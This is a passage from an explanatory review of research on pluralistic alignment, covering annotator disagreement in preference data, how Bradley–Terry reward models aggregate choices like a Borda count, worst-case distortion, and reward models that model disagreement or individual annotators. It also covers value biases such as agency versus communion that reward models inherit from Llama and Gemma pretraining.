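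If a dataset has few comparisons about abortion, a reward model scores responses on that topic based mostly on what it learned from other data. Still, no topic came from only one group of participants. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small clusters of similar prompts had at least as diverse a mix of participants as random sampling would produce.

### Which models people prefer, and who benefits

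Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others in participants' ratings. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject. Zephyr, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly when people could discuss anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

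Some of the regional shifts may be noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores of the top ten models were so close and variable that no clear winner emerged. A model could therefore move several places because of who was sampled, even if tastes did not differ by region.

In the third case study, the researchers examined what happens when one set of people chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group from PRISM's representative samples of the UK and the US, found the model that group rated highest, and checked how the wider population rated it. They also measured how often people picked that model when it was among the four on their screen.

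Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the US, all-male groups chose models that served the whole population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. People outside the group that made the choice tended to be worse off.

Groups of 100 White Americans chose models that the US population as a whole rated slightly higher than the models representative groups chose, but non-White Americans were worse off. The overall rating may have been higher because White people are the majority in the US, and the choices of 100 White people reflect the majority's taste more precisely than those of a mixed group of 100. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the all-White group was better to hire, and would miss the loss to non-White Americans.

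Better sampling also has limits. In the US sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Random picks would give 25%, but people still preferred another model more than half the time.

### Training on one group's feedback

PRISM's participants chose between finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback from different groups would produce different models. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

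The researchers report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression that usually measures changes in odds, so they probably don't mean that the scores differed by 18% or 44%. If half of the women rated a response at or above a certain level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of the men did.

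Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. In the differences below, 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Feedback compared | Trait scored | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
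| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. In the same project, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's.

A higher score for emotional awareness means that GPT-4o-mini rated the models trained on liberal or White annotators' feedback more highly, not that those annotators gave better feedback. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time, but conservative and Black participants had judged the original responses by a different standard. They might also judge the trained models differently, and might prefer the ones trained on their own group's feedback.

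It is also unclear whether these effects come from the groups or from the particular people in them. Agreement on toxicity within each group was low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The result doesn't depend on one model's design, since the experiment used seven models, but all seven learned from the same pool of participants. Repeating the experiment with new conservatives and liberals, or with groups formed at random, would better test whether politics made the difference.

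Even so, a small difference between groups can affect a reward model. Suppose 53% of one group prefers response A to response B, and 47% of another group does. Guessing someone's choice from her group would be right only 53% of the time. But a reward model trained on the first group's choices would score A about 0.12 higher than B, and one trained on the second group's would score it about 0.12 lower. Using each reward model to train a language model could then push the two language models in opposite directions.

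### Responses that give annotators a real choice

Hiring different annotators changes the data little if the responses they compare don't differ in ways that matter to them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses. Language models had generated the responses, and the researchers had selected some by hand to contrast secular with traditional values, and individual self-expression with economic and physical security.

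In every country, people's preferences were centred near the middle, with a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values. Language models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The range of answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. If a developer took four answers from one model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

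To see how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who agree completely. They had an AI judge pick, for each PRISM prompt, the response closest to one value, such as tradition, and then trained Llama models on these choices. When the judge chose between PRISM's original responses, the trained models expressed the intended value more strongly than the untrained ones only about half the time, close to chance. When it chose between responses from a single model instructed to represent diverse values, this rose to roughly 70–90%. A developer who hired only religious traditionalists, but showed them ordinary model responses, might therefore end up with much the same model as before.

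Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Researchers can therefore compare people who saw the same responses and have a better chance of telling a group's tastes from an individual's.

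Agarwal and colleagues used Community Alignment to train models for India and Brazil, and compared them with models trained on PLURAL, a dataset they built. PLURAL's preferences come from what people said in the values survey, not from choices between responses. Language models turned the survey answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons. Each comparison has a realistic dilemma, one response that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't.

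The researchers tested the models on 900 dilemmas and compared their answers with each country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and planning. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Training on Community Alignment helped moderately for India but not for Brazil. Indian participants who compared answers from the two kinds of model picked the PLURAL model's as more typical of Indian values 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, too close to an even split to count as a difference.

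This comparison does not isolate the difference between statements and choices, because PLURAL consists entirely of dilemmas about values, while Community Alignment also covers ordinary requests. The human judges saw only the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, and they judged what was typical of their country rather than what they wanted from a chatbot.

Models trained on data from separate countries were also much more alike than the countries themselves. The models trained on PLURAL preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural scores, so some of the improvement could have come from a shift that all the models shared. When Agarwal and colleagues trained models to imitate the preferred responses instead of learning from comparisons, 30% of the variation survived, so some of the loss came from the training method rather than the data.

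### What demographics leave out

Developers can balance a pool of annotators by age, gender and ethnicity without balancing it by values. In one small cluster of PRISM conversations, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people who asked the same thing still differed in which responses they preferred. Religion might explain some of those differences, but a developer who recruited by age and gender would not know which participants were religious.

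People with the same demographic profile and stated value can still make different choices. Suppose two women of the same age and education, from the same town, both say that honesty matters most in an AI. They ask whether a business plan will work. One picks a blunt "no" because it doesn't spare her feelings, and the other picks a hedged answer because nobody can be sure. Their demographics and survey answers about honesty would not have predicted this difference. A record of their earlier choices might have, if it included enough choices between confident and cautious answers.

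## How disagreement among annotators is turned into one score

When one annotator picks a blunt answer and another picks a hedged one, both choices go into the same dataset. The reward model gives each answer a single score, without data on who chose what. It combines the annotators' choices much like a voting rule, and can produce a ranking that none of them holds.

### What annotators disagree about

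Most preference datasets record one judgement per pair, which hides any disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

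The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Disagreement over a pair can have more than one cause.

| Source of disagreement | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
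| Aesthetic taste | Which poem, story or joke is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
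| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators miss or mind less | 14% | 24% |

Few of these disagreements are about moral principles. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so an annotator's choice is some evidence of how she understood it but very little evidence of her values.

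### Is it mostly noise?

Developers often take a majority vote on each pair and discard the dissenting judgements. This makes sense if the dissenters were careless or confused, and some evidence suggests that many are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which OpenAI's researchers compared summaries of online posts. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing them, they agreed on about 95%. Disagreements that disappear after discussion probably came from oversights or unclear standards, though some researchers may have given way to their colleagues.

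Gooding and Mansoor also trained four reward models on 2,000 of these comparisons each. The model trained on the comparisons with the least agreement was clearly the worst at predicting people's choices. Either noise or real differences in taste could explain this result. If readers' real preferences are split evenly between two summaries, a single-score model can learn no more from their votes than from coin flips. The most accurate model was trained on a mix of high- and low-agreement comparisons, so removing every contested pair isn't the best policy.

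Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements to causes such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts. But they inferred these causes by reading the responses, and their own labels agreed only moderately with each other (about 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Two responses can differ in length even when annotators disagreed about them for another reason.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators' helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart on a 0-to-4 scale for 43% of HelpSteer2 responses, and formed separate clusters for 28%. The researchers take this as evidence of structured disagreement, but three to five ratings per response are too few to show it. Suppose three annotators have no lasting differences, and each gives a score of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. This distribution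 has a single peak, at 2, yet about 40% of the time the three scores will have a gap in them, as 1, 2 and 4 do.

Following the same people across different texts gives better evidence. Orlikowski and colleagues found that knowing an annotator's ID number improved predictions of how that person would rate new texts. Noise would not carry over between texts, so some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that people contradicted themselves on nearly identical items, so some of the disagreement is noise.

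Ali and colleagues report that training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than training on majority votes. This is a good reason to keep the dissenting votes, whatever their cause. Even if all disagreement were noise, a 3–2 vote would suggest that two responses are close in quality and a 5–0 vote would suggest that they are not, but a majority label treats both votes the same.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much disagreement among annotators is noise. The share is probably different for a summary with a factual error than for a joke.

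### How reward models score contested pairs

If annotators split 60–40 on a pair, a well-fitted reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs their models had not seen. One model, trained to predict averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the preferred response 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

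The researchers conclude that reward models treat contested pairs much like agreed ones. That is a little strong for this model, whose score gap of 1.22 for contested pairs is about halfway between its gaps for agreement and for a tie. But score gaps were useless for finding contested pairs. If small gaps signaled disagreement, a contested pair would usually have a smaller gap than an agreed one. With the Bradley–Terry models, this happened only 44% to 49% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

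Training on majority labels only partly explains why reward models fail to identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on every annotator's vote, which should preserve the disagreement. On MultiPref, this lowered a Bradley–Terry model's average confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, but the model still couldn't identify the contested ones. A small gap between two responses' scores is also ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone finds the responses equally good or that people are sharply divided.

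AI judges also fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. A language model asked to compare pairs of MultiPref responses named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed theoretically what a reward model does when its input omits the reasons annotators differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, how she read the instructions, and momentary lapses, so their result applies to both noise and real disagreement.

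They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, after a voting rule named for the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count is its average win rate:

Borda count of A = average, over the other responses, of the share of choices in which A wins

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled equally often, and a model that can give each response any score. When the loss is as low as possible, a response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would reduce the loss. Since a higher score raises a response's predicted win rate against every other response, the response with the highest average win rate must get the highest score.

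Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, while 49% rank them B, C, A. In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%, and B beats C unanimously.

| Response | Win rate against the others | Average win rate | Score, all pairs sampled equally | Score, only pairs containing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 0.745 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
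| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.245 | −0.80 | −0.04 |

With all pairs sampled equally, B gets the highest score. The model predicts that A will beat B 33% of the time and C 69% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 51%, as the training objective requires. No three Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce all the votes, because A would have to score barely above both B and C while B scored far above C.

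If the developer samples only the pairs that contain A, the model gets no data showing that everybody prefers B to C. It can then fit the data exactly by scoring A 0.04 above both B and C, so A ranks first even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. A small change in the sampling can change the ranking. If A–B and A–C pairs are equally common, B overtakes A once B–C pairs make up just over 1% of the data.

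Developers can also change the winner by taking majority votes before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this replaces Borda count with Copeland, a voting rule that ranks responses by how many pairwise votes they win. In the example, A wins two, so it comes first. Near-duplicate responses, which language models produce all the time, can change the winner too. If the example included 50 slight rewordings of A, B would lose narrowly to so many responses that A would again come first. The paper describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though the developer must then decide what counts as close.

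Annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives them a reason to do so. If everyone in the 51% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.49 and C's would rise to 0.50, so their favourite, A, would come first with 0.51. Their recorded choices between B and C would then be the opposite of their real preferences.

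### When average win rate is a poor guide

Ranking by average win rate (Borda count) tends to favour responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. This is an advantage, but Halpern and colleagues point out that it can also favour bland responses.

The score does not measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to university. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but responses that mention them lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave them out.

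Borda count ranks responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Ordinary noise may come close to meeting this condition, but the condition fails when a few people care intensely about particular responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

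### A profile that nobody holds

In the three-response example, the pooled order is B, A, C, though no annotator ranked the responses that way. Pooling can likewise produce an order of values that no annotator holds, even if every annotator's choices perfectly match her stated priorities.

Suppose half the annotators say that candour is what matters in an AI, and the other half say warmth. Each group gives its own value a weight of 2 and the other value 0. When two responses differ only in candour, the first group picks the more candid one 88% of the time and the second group picks at random. Together they pick it 69% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.80 for warmth.

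The reward model therefore gives candour and warmth equal weight, though no annotator does, and it gives each less weight than the annotators who care about it would. It scores a candid response and a warm one equally, even though every annotator clearly prefers one of them. A survey of these annotators would not reveal the problem if it reported only averages, because their stated values also give the two equal weight on average.

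Training the language model can then undo the compromise. If 60% of annotators favoured candour, the reward model would score a candid response 0.36 above a warm one. As in the earlier 60–40 example, training with a small drift penalty could turn this gap into a near-certain choice of the candid response. The language model would then act almost entirely on the majority's profile, even though the reward model's profile would be a blend.

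A pooled model can even rank one response above another when every annotator prefers the other. In theory Borda count never does this, but real reward models score every response with the same parameters and can't set each score separately. For example, a model might score responses only by length. If everyone likes a 300-word response best, a 50-word one second and a 100-word one least, the model may learn to score longer responses higher and so rank the 100-word response above the 50-word one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such reversals can happen with many kinds of loss, including Bradley–Terry, when scores depend on a fixed set of features. Large reward models have far richer features than length, so this shows that reversals are possible but not how often they occur.

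### How much users can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person implied by pooled scores a "mythical user" and ask how well a model trained for this user would serve real ones. They give every user a utility from 0 to 1 for each response and assume that each chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model:

P(user picks A over B) = σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

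The larger k is, the more reliably people pick what they like. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the best achievable average utility.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

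Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks her least favourite response over her favourite 1% of the time. Then k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 81% give that response 0 and all others 0.1. The first group's preference is ten times as strong. But when that response is compared with another, the first group picks its favourite 99% of the time and the second group picks its favourite 61% of the time, so the first group's choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Overall, every response wins half its comparisons, so the data doesn't show that the first response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08.

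Gölz and colleagues compared standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a single score. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in a vote. The table gives worst-case distortion for k = 4.6.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
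| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with k |

RLHF does badly under a drift limit when the comparisons mostly involve responses that the language model rarely produces. Suppose annotators nearly always compare A or B with a popular response C, but the starting model almost never writes C and training must keep it close to its original behavior. RLHF then has to choose between A and B using scores that mostly reflect how each did against C. If the developer also samples the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

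These guarantees concern the worst case and don't mean that Nash learning always serves people better. In the earlier three-response example, it would always produce A, which beats each of the other two in a majority vote. Suppose the 51% group values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 49% group values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Then A gives an average utility of 0.51, and B gives 0.95. If instead the first group values B at only 0.1, and the second values B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, A still gives 0.51 but B gives 0.15. The rankings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the votes which method chose better.

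### Reward models that express disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, does this in two ways. One version gives each response a mean score m and a standard deviation s, and predicts choices from both:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like σ, turns a number into a probability. The other version divides the scale into steps and gives each step a probability.

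They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Pooling the two sets hides which goal each annotator had. The response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combined data. The mean-and-deviation version had detected the hidden context without having the annotators' goals as input.

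The range can also make a model safer. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when the researchers compared average scores. But when they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so this rule penalises it.

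The next table compares these results with two later methods. Zhang and colleagues' models also learn whether an annotator's preference was slight or strong. Wang and colleagues' model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a possible score, so repeated runs can produce a distribution of any shape.

| Method | Gain over a single-score model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, stepped scale | Prefers harmful response to 13.4% of jailbreaks, down from 25.1% | Accuracy on helpfulness falls from 68.2% to 66.2% |
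| Zhang and colleagues, mean and deviation | Detection of contested MultiPref pairs rises from 0.46 to 0.62 | Needs several graded judgements per pair; accuracy unchanged |
| Zhang and colleagues, stepped scale | Detection of contested HelpSteer2 pairs rises from 0.48 to 0.65 | Accuracy falls from 68.3% to 65.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average benchmark score rises from 62.3 to 66.2 | 32 runs per response, each with 10 steps |

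The gains are limited and depend on details such as the training loss. When Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-deviation model with Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss, it predicted only 53.3% of MultiPref choices correctly, little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues' model produced score distributions with multiple peaks for 63% of the responses on which annotators were polarised, but also for 38% of those on which they roughly agreed.

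Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise choices alone can't show how large the disagreement is on any fixed scale, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so those models and judges partly determine what the trained model scores as good.

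### Models of individual annotators

A range of scores shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view. A developer who wants to serve both users who prefer candour and those who prefer warmth needs to know which users are in each group.

Annotator-specific reward models try to learn this. A common design has a few scoring functions that everyone shares and a set of personal weights:

score for annotator n = w₁(n) × V₁(response) + w₂(n) × V₂(response) + …

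With one function for candour and one for warmth, weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) would reproduce both groups' preferences exactly. But the developer needs to know which choices came from the same person, which *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) counts as a drawback of existing methods. Data per person is also scarce. In PRISM-X, learning a few numbers for each participant raised ratings by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with a model trained on everyone's pooled choices.

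Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator instead of one can be enough to work out what types of preference exist in the population and how common each is. Developers lose this information if they discard the annotator IDs that link each person's comparisons.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does not need annotator IDs. It trains a small group of reward models so that the share of models that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. Two to four models often matched the vote shares noticeably better than any single model could. The developer still has to decide what to do when the models disagree, such as show the user several answers or pick one of the models at random.

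Grouping users can be a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended Nash learning to groups that can overlap, so that a user might count as both a student and a parent. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires data on each user's groups both in training and in use, and small groups require more data. Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

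Some responses affect people other than the user, and a developer may want one policy for all users on matters such as requests for dangerous information. Jury methods keep the annotators' models separate but combine their verdicts. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits functions shared across annotators and weights specific to each, treats the resulting models as potential jurors, and then selects and adapts a jury. The developer can choose who is on the jury instead of accepting the mix of annotators the contractor happened to hire.

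The jurors are still predictions, so a juror based on six conversations may misrepresent the person it stands for. The jury also needs a voting rule. With the 51% and 49% groups from the earlier example, a jury that voted on pairs would choose A, while one that used average win rates would choose B.

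## What the reward model brings from pretraining

A reward model's scores depend on its pretraining as well as on annotators' choices. Except for its final layer, a reward model starts out as a language model trained on a huge amount of text. Before it learns from any annotator's choices, it already represents ideas such as freedom, family and obedience, and may associate some of them more closely than others with being good.

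Preference data shows which response won for particular prompts. For other prompts the reward model has to extrapolate, and how it does so depends partly on what it learned in pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models. On held-out pairs about helpfulness, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

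Preference data therefore doesn't fully determine the scores, so pretraining can also affect them. This experiment doesn't show that the differences concern values, since the reward models might differ only in how they score the length of a summary.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

One way to look for a reward model's values is to ask a question with a one-word answer and have the model score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call this exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. The researchers paired every token with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the tokens by score for each of ten leading open reward models. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 family, whose models have about 256,000 tokens,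 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, whose models have about 128,000.

One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

The two models differ less than their top-scoring words suggest. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "LOVE" scored 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives "freedom" only a 53% chance of beating "LOVE". The gap was wider in the Gemma-based model, where "freedom" was not among the top 22 tokens, so "LOVE" would have at least a 68% chance of beating it.

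Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" question, eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and five did after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. They suggest that the pattern comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict common words more often. It could also arise if annotators prefer familiar words.

Across all ten models, this first study found weaker evidence that the base model mattered. Models that shared a base model tended to produce more similar rankings. But once the researchers accounted for developer, size and position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, the base model's contribution was small and only marginally significant. These factors are hard to separate in such a small sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and placed in RewardBench's top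 five, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion parameters or placed above tenth.

### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more systematically, using two broad categories from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated word lists for both. Some entries were stems such as "win*", which the researchers completed by hand so that "winter" would not count as a word about achievement.

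They used the same ten reward models to score the words on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the "best" versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the "worst" versions, both differences reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect.

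The reversal helps to rule out the simpler explanation that Llama-based models gave agency words high scores whatever the question. If they had, they would also have ranked those words higher as answers to "the worst thing". The reversal is less consistent in a second set of word lists, which covers five moral concerns. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst, as expected. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction for both questions, so they may have little to do with what the models treat as good.

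Llama-based reward models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. On average, 3.67 of the ten highest-scoring tokens in Llama-based models were about communion and 2.33 were about agency, compared with 5 and 0 in Gemma-based models.

### The same split in the base models

If these differences came from the base models, they should be visible before reward model training. Christian and colleagues therefore asked two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the same questions and recorded the probability each gave to 82 nouns from the lists. Llama again ranked agency nouns higher, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about "the worst thing".

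They found this in both the pretrained-only versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained further to act as assistants. The result in the pretrained-only versions matters more here because Meta and Google use preference data in their own instruction tuning, so a split that appeared only in the instruction-tuned versions could have come from those companies' annotators.

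To find out which words separate the two models most, the researchers treated the difference between them as a reward model. In the theory of RLHF, a starting model, a set of scores and a drift penalty β together determine the optimal new model. Running that calculation backwards gives the scores that would turn one model into another:

implicit reward = β × ln(q / p) + a constant for the prompt

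Here p is the probability that the first model gives an answer, and q is the probability that the second model gives it. An answer has a high implicit reward if the second model gives it much more often than the first does. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The formula describes the reward that would have produced the second model if it had been trained from the first, whether or not it was.

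Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and "Love" 60% of the time, while Llama answers "Freedom" 50% of the time and "Love" 15% of the time. If we set β to 1 and ignore the constant, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is ln(50/5) ≈ 2.30 for "Freedom" and ln(15/60) ≈ −1.39 for "Love".

The raw formula has a practical flaw. If a meaningless token has a one-in-a-trillion chance in Gemma and a one-in-a-billion chance in Llama, its implicit reward is 6.91, far above that of "Freedom", though neither model would ever say it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each difference by the token's average probability in the two models:

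weighted score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 in the example, and the meaningless token scores almost exactly zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score ranked all ten as the words that had changed most.

When they applied it to the real models, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies shared, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the same single question. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

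### How much preference data it takes to change this

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the same preference data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on each saved version.

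In a run with about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions and then stopped, with more than half of the training left. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently moved the two models closer together but did not close the gap.

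The researchers repeated the training with different amounts of data from a second source and with a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. They also tested existing reward models from another team.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed early, then remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Smaller with more data; roughly 100,000 or more needed to offset it |
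| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularisation | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

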